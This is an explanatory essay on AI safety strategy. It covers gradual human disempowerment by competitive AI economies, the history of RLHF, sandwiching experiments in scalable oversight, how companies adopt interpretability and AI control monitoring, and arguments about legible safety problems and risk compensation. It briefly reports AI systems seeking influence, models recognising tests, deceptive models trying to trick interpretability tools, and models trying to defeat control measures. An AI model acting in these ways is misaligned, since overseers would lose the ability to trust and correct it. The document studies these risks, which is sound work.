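In the milder outcome they describe, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the severe one, AI industries outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, which could lead to extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. People can depend on machines without losing control of them. Cities have depended on electricity for a century, for example,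 and people still decide how to generate it.

The cultural part of the argument is the most speculative, but it has a small precedent. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Even when these models came from other companies, they could adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could reproduce it easily.

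### Three related arguments

Christiano described a similar danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that AI will help people most with goals that are easy to measure. A political campaign can measure whether it persuaded a voter much more easily than whether it helped the voter work out what is true. A police force can reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. As AI gets better at meeting such targets, the targets become worse measures of what people wanted. He also described how some AI systems could seek influence for themselves, which could end in a sudden collapse.

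In a discussion of *some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic ai*, Christiano said he expected organisations with measurable goals to outcompete the rest because AI makes such goals easier to pursue, not because competition itself becomes stronger. Another participant objected that this would happen only if an organisation's success depended on measurements and not on actual results. A construction company, for example, can impress its clients with good statistics, but it also has to build bridges that stay up.

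Competition plays a larger part in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). ("Multipolar" means having many powerful actors instead of one.) In Critch's main story, companies buy software to help their managers, and it becomes good enough to replace them. The automated companies trade fastest with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else. People receive plenty of cheap goods, so they can't easily convince a court that the companies have harmed them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies, whose factories gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

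Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and grow faster. People lose control in every version, because whoever automates next gains an advantage. Stopping a single company or AI system would therefore change who automates but not the result.

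In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) worry more about the people who own or govern the AI. They compare a future AI economy to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and so has little reason to invest in its citizens. They call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse" when the income comes from AI.

However, rentier states differ a lot in how well their people fare. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had each kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists who made the comparison think such rulers spend more on their people when they feel more threatened. That explanation is worrying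 because rulers would have less to fear if AI can run the police and the army.

| Account | Why people lose influence | Who or what gains it | Would it help if every AI did what its user wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | AI systems, or nobody in particular | Not enough |
| What failure looks like | AI meets measurable targets better than real goals | Systems that are good at meeting targets | Mostly, if AI understood what people really wanted |
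| Production web | Competition rewards faster production | Automated companies | Partly, but competition would also have to weaken |
| Intelligence curse | Powerful people stop needing workers | AI companies, and governments that tax them | Only if ordinary people had such AI too |

### A company that has to follow its rivals

Suppose ten freight companies each have $100 million a year in revenue and $95 million in costs. Each pays 100 managers $100,000 to set prices and choose routes. Then the companies gain access to an AI system that does a manager's job better for $10,000 a year, a price that Drago and Laine use in a similar example. A company that replaced all its managers would save $9 million a year.

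The companies that switch can afford to cut their prices. If all ten switch, competition might lower prices by 9%, so each company earns $91 million for the same amount of freight. The table shows one company's annual profit, depending on what it and its rivals do.

| | Rivals keep their managers | Rivals replace them and cut prices |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its managers | $5 million | −$4 million |
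| Company replaces them | $14 million | $5 million |

Each company makes more money by replacing its managers, whatever its rivals do. But once all ten have done it, each makes the same $5 million as before. Freight is 9% cheaper, and 1,000 managers have lost their jobs. A company could keep a few managers to approve the AI's decisions, but Drago and Laine expect that human supervisors would eventually slow the system down and make its results worse.

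The managers had some influence that nobody noticed. Perhaps they kept open a loss-making route to a remote town because a few of them had grown up there. The AI closes the route, as the owners would want.

No single owner, developer or government can keep human managers in charge. An owner who refuses to automate loses $4 million a year and eventually loses the company. The developer can't help by making the AI more obedient, because it already does what the owners ask. A government could require human managers, but foreign companies might then take the business. Keeping the managers would require a rule or agreement that covers all the competitors at once.

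This would not matter much if it happened only in freight, because the managers could find other jobs, as people did after earlier inventions. But if AI can do those jobs too, and the same happens in most industries, people will lose their main source of income and much of their bargaining power. Most of that harm is an externality that no freight company has to pay for. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the process down.

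### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

A commenter on Critch's essay objected that an aligned company could automate just as fully, trade just as fast, and still use its resources as its shareholders wished. This seems right for shareholders, but it is less reassuring for people who lived on wages and own no shares. Shareholders may also dislike where the whole economy is heading and be unable to change it individually.

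Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI risk, made a broader objection in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as manipulative news feeds. He expected people either to correct the problem or to lose control almost completely, with little time in between. Christiano's own median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

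*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, argues that if AI were well aligned, more competent than people and better motivated, it would be a mistake not to let it run much of the government. It estimates that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment or from a small group seizing power, and expects people to deal with the problems as they emerge.

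But somebody has to decide whose wishes a government's AI follows. If it obeys the president personally, the country could become a dictatorship. If it serves the state in general, there may be no particular person who can correct it.

AI advisers could at least warn users who are losing influence. A warning would not help the freight companies much, because their owners already know. An honest adviser might also tell a citizen that the only remedy was drastic government reform, but refuse to help bring it about because its developer had forbidden it to destabilise governments. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that even a perfectly loyal AI would not protect its user from competition. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* compared people who have loyal AI advocates to monkeys who have human representatives. The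 monkeys would matter less and less to the economy even if their representatives were sincere.

Advisers could help more by making agreements easier to reach. Ten freight companies, or a hundred countries, might agree on limits that they could not negotiate or monitor without AI. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates and better tools for bargaining. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will improve cooperation as quickly as it intensifies competition.

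### Votes, property and new laws

People would still have votes. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and is still a democracy that looks after its citizens, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't depend on workers. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army. If AI did that work too, elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to write the laws and explain them.

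They would also still have property, and some could live on income from capital. Suppose a family's investments grow by 5% a year, after spending, in an economy that grows by 30%. After ten years the family is 63% richer, but its wealth has shrunk by about 88% relative to the economy. It could keep up by owning a share of everything and spending very little, but many people have no investments at all. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which had most of the advantages when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

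Some jobs may survive because customers prefer people. Most parents, for instance, would probably rather have a human teach their children. Drago and Laine reply that parents without wages couldn't pay the teacher, and that a government with no use for educated workers would have little reason to pay instead.

A slow change should at least leave time to pass laws, but governments may have less reason to pass them as AI supplies more of their revenue. *Position* (2026) therefore argues for taxing AI while governments still depend on workers. It overstates its comparison with oil states by claiming that most people in Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's fall in child mortality. But its advice about when to tax AI doesn't depend on that claim.

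Governments may also attend to the wrong part of the problem. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which governments keep giving emergency relief to collapsing industries while people's role in the economy slowly disappears. The scenario fits governments' usual preference for problems that voters can see, but it isn't evidence that these events will happen.

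Even a good law might not last. Christiano told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to undo such changes, because almost everyone active in the world by then, including AI systems, would not want them undone. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because they become more tempting to break as they become more expensive. The ozone treaty lasted partly because giving up CFCs was cheap, but limiting AI could mean giving up much of an economy's growth.

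Researchers also disagree about which laws would help. The Oxford economist Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool for spreading the benefits of AI. Breaking up a dominant AI company would probably reduce the concentration of power that worries Drago and Laine. But competition removed the managers in the freight example, so more of it could make Critch's problem worse.

All these arguments are weaker if AI progress stalls. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress. If companies still needed people for a tenth of their tasks and couldn't operate without that work, those people could have a lot of bargaining power.

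Hanson's more basic objection is that every generation loses control to the next. Our ancestors would have disliked much of modern life, and he regards AI as another kind of descendant. But he has also warned of "cultural drift", in which societies stop weeding out harmful customs and eventually suffer a catastrophe.

Human descendants have human bodies, so their society would still have to provide food and clean air, while a society of machines might not. People alive today could also lose control within their own lifetimes instead of leaving the world to their grandchildren. But someone who values AI successors as much as human ones may see little wrong with a peaceful handover, and economic data could not settle that disagreement.

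### What the data show

Some evidence suggests that users like AI that weakens their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to believe something false, adopt values that were not their own, or act against their values. Some users, for example, had Claude write whole romantic messages for them and appeared to send these unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

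The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk were rated positively more often than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although this may only reflect a change in which users gave feedback. A company that trained its models to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse. But the study covers individual conversations, and a person can ask a chatbot for dating advice without losing any influence over the government.

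Economic data are closer to the main argument, but they are hard to interpret. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of American gross domestic income, down from about 58% around 1970. These figures leave out what self-employed people earn from their work, which is one reason they aren't comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give. Much of the fall came before ChatGPT, and very high profits at a few companies can lower labour's share of income without anyone losing a job.

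Drago and Laine predict that large companies will stop hiring junior staff before they replace anyone else. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen relative to employment in less exposed jobs. This fits the prediction, though other causes, such as higher interest rates, may explain part of the fall.

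Rising wages could be misleading too. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Rising wages would therefore be consistent with both lasting prosperity and the early years of gradual disempowerment.

Drago and Laine suggest also watching where governments get their money. In 2022, the average government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If rich countries came to depend on a few AI companies as much as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, that would be a much clearer warning than a small fall in labour's share, but it would come late, because those governments would already need their citizens less.

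### Who works on it

Critch complained in 2021 that researchers who worried about AI catastrophes hardly overlapped with those who studied how AI agents behave in groups. Research on gradual disempowerment was still in its "beta" stage in August 2025, according to Duvenaud. Earlier that year, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

Some people do have jobs that let them work on the problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* had six authors, who worked at universities, small research organisations and ARIA, a British government research agency. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs and describes the company's approach to protecting users' privacy in Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). Customers may well pay for AI that keeps their knowledge private, which would help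 workers keep some bargaining power.

Companies are much more likely to pay for reliable AI than for other safety work. A freight company will buy a reliable AI system, but it has no reason to fund research on how people could keep their influence once every freight company uses one. Politicians have more reason to act because voters are afraid of losing their jobs. But they could satisfy many of those voters with an income from the state, which would make people more dependent on the state.

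The case for leaving safety to others is therefore weak here, because companies profit from the changes that cause the problem. One reader of Critch's essay argued that a slower takeoff would greatly reduce the danger from a single rogue AI but reduce the danger from competition much less. If so, competition could be the main remaining risk in a sufficiently slow takeoff.

It is very uncertain how much good an extra researcher could do. In 2024 Critch put the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control at 50%, far higher than the estimate in the rough notes would suggest. Even if gradual disempowerment is only a tenth as likely as catastrophic misalignment, the 1/r rule favours working on it if the two are equally bad and equally tractable and it gets less than a tenth as much research, which it probably does. But it may be much less tractable, because a new researcher would first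 have to work out how to measure people's influence and which limits competing countries might accept.

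## Does it help to develop safety methods early for companies to adopt later?

A small group of researchers may do a lot of good by solving a safety problem first, even if companies would eventually solve it themselves. The safety community has much less money and staff than the industry, but it can start before any company has a reason to. If a tested method is ready when companies need one, they can put their resources into using it instead of searching for one.

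Developing a safety method early helps only if the method still works on later systems, which may be far more capable than the ones researchers tested it on. Companies also have to know about the method, and it has to be cheap enough for them to use. Even then, the early work makes a difference only if companies would otherwise have found the method later or settled for a worse one. This is hard to check because nobody can observe what companies would have done without the early work.

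### From video games to ChatGPT

RLHF is the best-known safety method that companies adopted. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train a system to take actions that people judged to be good. He remembers that most machine-learning researchers thought this was impractical because human judgements cost too much.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a few hours of human judgement could be enough to train an AI. A person watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the AI practised getting high scores from it. People judged less than 1% of what the AI did.

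The reward model scores each moment of a clip. If the scores in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices. From about an hour of these choices, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, though it is unclear how anyone would write a formula that rewards a good backflip.

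The basic idea predates the work of Christiano and colleagues. They cite a long line of research on learning from human ratings, and say their method follows the same approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. The experiments in those papers involved much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues made the approach practical for modern neural networks, and presented this as a step towards dealing with misalignment.

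Extending the method to language took longer than Christiano expected. A prototype in 2017 wasn't promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but OpenAI didn't complete its first such project until 2019, under Geoffrey Irving.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, then trained models to summarise Reddit posts using about 65,000 human comparisons. People preferred a fairly small model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The method was expensive because it required thousands of hours of human labour. It also had a flaw that still matters, which is that when the researchers pushed a model too hard towards high scores from the reward model, the scores kept rising while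 people liked the summaries less.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to versions of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. People preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, the RLHF models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

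This training took about 1.6% as much computing power as GPT-3's original training. At first it made the models worse at some standard language tests, a decline researchers call an alignment tax. Mixing in some of the original training removed most of it. Ouyang and colleagues thought keeping the tax low mattered a great deal, since a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption".

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. RLHF had gone from video games to a mass-market product in about five and a half years. It worked on models far larger than those it was first used on, it was cheap, and it made the product better. Companies could also easily learn about it because its developers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

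### How much a year is worth

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, thought it reasonably likely that without Christiano it would have taken "another year or so" for anyone to publish a human-feedback paper similar in scale and quality to the one on summaries.

There is evidence that the wait would have been shorter. By 2019, Böhm and others had trained a model to summarise news using people's ratings of 2,500 summaries, in a paper that Stiennon and colleagues cite. But their dataset was much smaller than OpenAI's, and their work does not show that anyone else was about to build a system on OpenAI's scale.

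A critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* suggests that companies would have taken longer to develop RLHF without the early work. The critic says that by the time of ChatGPT, no other company focused on making AI more capable had built its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. Christiano replied that somebody would certainly have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He believed that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have used it, or something just as good, without his earlier work.

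They also disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought that training on good examples of conversation would have worked almost as well, and that people were mainly responding to a free and convenient chatbot. He had seen real but modest differences between two OpenAI models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with RLHF. The critic thought good examples would have been much harder to produce, especially for teaching a model what to avoid.

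If Christiano is right about this, companies had a fairly good substitute for RLHF, so its early arrival did less good and less harm than it would have without one. (Some people think it did more harm than good.) Even so, he thought "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". Without RLHF, companies might have relied on cruder fixes that gave them less control over what they were rewarding.

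Developing a safety method a year earlier is worth much less than the method itself. It prevents a catastrophe only if the method would otherwise have arrived less than a year too late. In the earlier example of a five-year takeoff, the fix for models that behave well only in tests came 18 months too late. Finding the method a year sooner would still leave the fix six months late. If someone else also saved a year on detection or agreement, the fix would arrive six months before it was needed.

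Nobody knows the deadline, so the value of having a safety method a year earlier depends on probabilities. If there is a 5% chance that the deadline falls within that year, and a 5% chance that this particular method is what prevents the catastrophe, then the extra year has a 0.25% chance of averting it. If gaining that year took 30 researcher-years of work, that is a 1 in 12,000 chance per researcher-year.

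That is close to the 1 in 9,200 chance in the earlier example of a field that does only 1,000 researcher-years of work, and far better than the 1 in 920,000 chance in a field that does 100,000. All these numbers are invented, but they show that someone can do a lot of good by working on a problem that industry would have solved only a year later, if a small team is enough to solve it that much sooner.

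Developing a safety method a year earlier is more valuable if it lets researchers begin the next step sooner. This was much of Christiano's reason for working on RLHF. More ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, need the same components, and he thought researchers would struggle to make progress on them before anyone had built RLHF.

He later said that the most convincing argument against his work's impact was that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on models like GPT-3. He had expected the methods to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need, so researchers spent part of their head start waiting for better models.

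### What Cotra expected companies to leave out

Cotra made her estimate while arguing for more research of this kind. GPT-3 had been trained on a lot of medical text, but it tended to answer questions about illness like a random internet user. She wanted researchers to find out how to get a model's best advice even when the people training it knew less about medicine than it did. She saw this as practice for supervising systems that know more than anyone.

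Cotra expected AI companies to do some of this research anyway, since they all want useful models. But she thought they would choose easy tasks, where imitating people is good enough or a program can score the answers. She also expected them to rely on fixes for one particular product, as makers of self-driving cars did, and often to train a larger model instead of getting more out of the one they had.

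She thought safety researchers, by contrast, should look for tasks where it is hard to tell whether a model is performing as well as it can. They should keep the model the same size and prefer methods that would work in any subject and on a model a hundred times larger. She also thought it mattered who did the work, because an engineer who used human feedback to improve Facebook's news feed would be less likely to spend a career on the problems of much stronger AI.

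Her rough guess was that all projects based on human demonstrations and feedback received at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with tens of millions for other alignment research. The field already had funding, but she claimed that few people in it worked on the hard part, and that it was small enough for newcomers to make each other more useful.

Her prediction about product-specific fixes looks less accurate in 2026. The leading companies sell general models that customers use for thousands of purposes, so they have a strong commercial reason to want methods that work across subjects and on the next model. Her prediction about hard-to-judge tasks has held up better. AI agents can now reduce many faults that a benchmark measures, but companies have made much less progress on tasks where nobody can reliably score the answer.

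### Sandwiching

Cotra also proposed studying such tasks with an experiment she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people but worse than experts. The less skilled group tries to get expert-level work from the model without help from the experts, who check the results at the end. For example, people who can't program might try to get good code from a model, and software engineers would then review it.

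The non-experts are in the position everyone will be in once AI knows more than any expert, except that experts can still find their mistakes. If the non-experts keep succeeding on the first attempt across many tasks, researchers have some reason to trust the technique they used when no expert is available.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the first such experiment at Anthropic. Scalable oversight means supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Participants answered difficult exam questions, and questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. They could question a chatbot that often made mistakes.

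| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, combining their votes | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, although all they did was converse with it. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic. They also learned to restart the conversation and ask again to see whether its answer changed.

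However, the experiment was easier than Cotra's design. Participants couldn't retrain the model, and they saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody could show them in the situation the experiment is meant to represent. Bowman and colleagues report results for only four people per task because they excluded one participant in each group whose unaided score was higher than the model's.

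The participants were also overconfident. When their combined votes on the exam questions indicated 99% confidence, they were right 81% of the time. The model wasn't trying to mislead them, so they might have done worse with one that was.

Researchers have continued to use the design. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version in which a small model replaces the non-experts, and its imperfect labels train a larger model. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a strong model as it writes software requirements, and experts take part only as judges. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in other research, the benefit of combining people with AI depended heavily on the task. We may therefore learn little from Bowman and colleagues' result about tasks such as checking a model's alignment research.

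Yudkowsky found Cotra's proposal interesting when he commented on a draft. He thought the experiment could show whether a method keeps a system from fooling easily fooled people, as long as the system is too weak to fool the experts and doesn't expect them to check. Both conditions are harder to meet in 2026, since models often recognise tests and outperform experts at a growing number of tasks. Researchers can run the experiment only while some people are still better than the model, which is a good reason to have started early.

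### Showing that a rule is possible

Critch gives a separate reason to develop methods early that applies even if no company wants them. Governments are reluctant to demand something that looks impossible. A company can say that nobody could comply if the necessary technique is ten years away, but that excuse is much harder to believe if the technique exists or one company already uses it.

On this view, a researcher should try to predict what the public will demand of AI over the next 10 to 30 years and start working on ways to provide it. Critch thought research on interpretability and fairness already did this. He also warned researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions were, since governments need to be able to believe what researchers tell them.

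Watermarking AI-made content followed roughly this order. In August 2023 Google DeepMind introduced SynthID, which hides a software-detectable mark in AI-made images. The EU's AI Act, published in its final form eleven months later, requires providers to mark AI-made content in a machine-readable form. The marks have to be reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", so a better technique can make the duty more demanding without a new law. Lawmakers might still have included the duty if watermarks hadn't existed.

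California's SB 53 is an example closer to misalignment. Anthropic published its first framework for managing catastrophic risks in 2023, and other leading developers followed. In 2025, California required large developers to have one. These companies would have struggled to argue that the law's main requirement was impossible, because they were already doing a version of it.

Governments sometimes demand a technology before it is ready. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut some emissions by about 90% within a few years, before they had a proven way to do so, and catalytic converters became common in new American cars from 1975. Regulators could check compliance by measuring exhaust emissions. Nobody can yet measure misalignment that well, so a law requiring aligned models would be hard to enforce. This makes Critch's argument especially strong for tests of misalignment.

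### Why companies adopt some methods and not others

Interpretability has moved from research papers into the assessment of new models. Anthropic, for example, uses it to look for signs that its models recognise when they are being tested. Customers don't ask for this, but it gives the company information that ordinary tests can miss.

These tools may not keep working on stronger systems. When Cotra was writing her proposal, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger told her that once a model is actively trying to trick such tools, "we've already lost". He hoped developers would use them earlier, to find ways of training models that don't become deceptive.

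In 2023, Greenblatt and others proposed AI control methods that should work even if a model is trying to defeat them. The 2024 count of company safety papers included none on AI control. The monitoring that OpenAI extended after the Hugging Face break-in is similar to what control researchers had proposed, though security engineers might have designed it without their work.

Companies have been much slower to take up debate and other methods for supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors. Researchers proposed debate in 2018 and have made progress with such methods in limited settings. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found "no documented case" of a leading AI company using them in production. Companies keep many details of their training secret, so some may use simple versions, as Shlegeris expected, without outsiders knowing.

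| Method | Early proposal or demonstration | Cost to the company | What the company gains | Known use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2017 | About 1.6% of GPT-3's training computation, plus human labour | A product that customers prefer | Widespread since 2022 |
| Interpretability in assessments | Gradual, over many years | Mostly specialists' time | Warning of faults that tests miss | Anthropic's assessments of new models |
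| Monitoring agents for dangerous actions | 2023, for control methods | About 20% more computation for monitored models at OpenAI | Fewer break-ins and lawsuits | Extended at OpenAI after the July break-in |
| Debate and similar methods | 2018 | Extra computation and human time | Little, while people or programs can check most answers | None documented in production |

Cost doesn't explain the whole pattern. After the break-in, OpenAI accepted a cost for monitoring that Ouyang and colleagues might have considered a high tax. The need for debate is less obvious than the need for monitoring, because a company can make a great deal of money from tasks with answers that people or programs can check, and a model that misleads its supervisors on other tasks may cause no complaints.

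It also helps if a method's developers work at a company that would use it. The people behind RLHF could test it on OpenAI's own models and then help turn it into a product. An outside group may not know whether its method suits a company's systems, and may need to build a version that engineers can easily install.

Even a company that has a method may not use it where it matters, as OpenAI found in July with its monitoring programs.

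## Can solving problems that others would solve do harm?

Wei Dai thinks that solving a safety problem shortly before companies would have solved it anyway may make a catastrophe more likely. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he argues that such work can make dangerous AI arrive sooner, much as making AI more capable does.

Wei Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers recognise it as unsolved. They are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy one, until its legible problems look solved. But they overlook or misunderstand illegible problems, so they may deploy or allow an AI while those are still unsolved.

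Suppose leaders will deploy a very powerful AI as soon as they see no open problems. Industry needs 24 months to solve the one legible problem, and a few specialists need 22 months to solve an illegible one. Without outside help, both problems are solved by the time the AI is deployed in month 24. If altruists help industry solve the legible problem in month 18, the AI is deployed six months earlier, when the specialists still need four more months. The altruists' help has then increased the danger, because the AI is deployed with the illegible problem unsolved.

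If the illegible problem needed 30 months instead, the specialists would be too late even without the altruists. But someone who convinced leaders before month 24 that the problem was real would make them wait for the solution. Wei Dai therefore considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it. He ranks it above working on the problem directly, because companies are unlikely to use a solution to a problem they don't recognise.

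By the same logic, a research project can start out useful and become harmful. Once leaders recognise the problem it addresses, further work on it brings deployment closer while other problems are still illegible. Wei Dai wants researchers to change direction at that point.

### Examples of illegible problems

Wei Dai's examples of problems that are legible to most AI companies include a model that says it wants to wipe out humanity or helps terrorists build biological weapons. He at first avoided giving examples of illegible problems because most readers would not see why they were problems. Five days later he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a list of problems he had spent years trying to explain.

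Many of the problems are philosophical, such as what makes a moral claim true and how a rational agent should make decisions. Others involve people's reactions to AI, which might manipulate them or give them so much power that their values change for the worse. The list also includes the difficulty of winning an AI race while being careful, and the danger that AI systems will coordinate so well that power and resources become concentrated.

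Wei Dai thinks some of the problems he has raised have become more legible, perhaps partly because of his efforts. Manipulation is probably one of them, since the European code of practice requires providers that follow it to assess the risk of it. The difficulty of being careful in a race is another, since leading companies now openly ask for limits that would bind their competitors too.

He considers AI's philosophical competence a problem that is still largely illegible. People may ask AI systems to help settle questions about values and the long-term future, but these systems may be much worse at philosophy than at science or programming. When Forethought interviewed him about this in June 2026, it still described illegible problems as ones hardly anyone had noticed.

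Some problems may be illegible because they aren't very important. A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* asked for an example of a once-esoteric problem that later gained a convincing story of how it could cause a catastrophe. The commenter argued that the longer people fail to find such a story, the less likely the problem is to be dangerous. The commenter also thought that many philosophical questions could wait until after human-level AI, provided people could still correct it. That seems right for some questions, but people who postpone them may end up relying on AI for the answers, so work on its philosophical competence can't wait as long.

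### Would leaders wait?

Wei Dai's argument assumes that leaders stop when they can see an unsolved problem. One commenter called this the "halt assumption" and was sceptical of it. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expected competition to make companies deploy an AI even if they could see that it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

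If companies will deploy whether or not the legible problem is solved, solving it makes everyone safer. The table adds a version of the example in which a rival's progress leads the company to deploy in month 20, regardless of how far its research has progressed. Each problem still unsolved at deployment carries a separate 10% chance of catastrophe.

| | Deployment | Problems still open | Chance of catastrophe |
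|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait, no extra work | Month 24 | None | 0% |
| Leaders wait, altruists solve the legible problem early | Month 18 | Illegible | 10% |
| Leaders don't wait, no extra work | Month 20 | Both | 19% |
| Leaders don't wait, altruists solve the legible problem early | Month 20 | Illegible | 10% |

The altruists add 10 percentage points of risk if leaders wait and remove 9 if they don't. With these numbers, their work does harm on average only if leaders are more than about 47% likely to wait.

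The example also makes the six months unusually important. If the illegible problem would take 20 years to solve, it will still be unsolved whether deployment comes in month 18 or month 24, so the altruists lose nothing by helping with the legible one. Wei Dai suspects that short pauses are worth surprisingly little compared with long ones. If so, his case for making problems legible is stronger than his case against solving the legible ones.

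Research on AI races gives some support to both answers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind became more willing to choose unsafe development over safe development. A company that is behind may not wait for a safety solution. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies can keep racing indefinitely if the risk of a shared disaster is low, but not if it is high. A fix that lowers the risk could therefore restart a race.

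Wei Dai replied that the sceptics could replace "legible" with "actually likely to gate deployment". The logic then holds, but the argument covers far fewer problems. For example, one commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because of flaws in the document describing how its models should behave. On that view, work on the document would improve the models without leading to their earlier release. This example bears on Wei Dai's original concern, because he had worked out his argument after feeling uneasy that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic.

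### Safer systems and riskier choices

Part of Wei Dai's worry is what economists call risk compensation, in which people take more risks when something becomes safer, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell works out when this could cancel the benefit of AI safety research.

In his model, outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and a company then chooses how capable an AI to deploy, C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The company values a catastrophe at 0, life without the AI at k, and success at C + k. It therefore chooses C to maximise

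(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

The company's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k. If k is 0, the company offsets every safety improvement by deploying more capable AI, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe stays at about 37% however much safety work outsiders do. If k is positive, which seems more realistic, safety work makes things worse. The table sets k at 1 and also shows what happens if a law limits C to 1.

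| Safety work | Capability the company chooses | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance if a law limits capability to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 88% |

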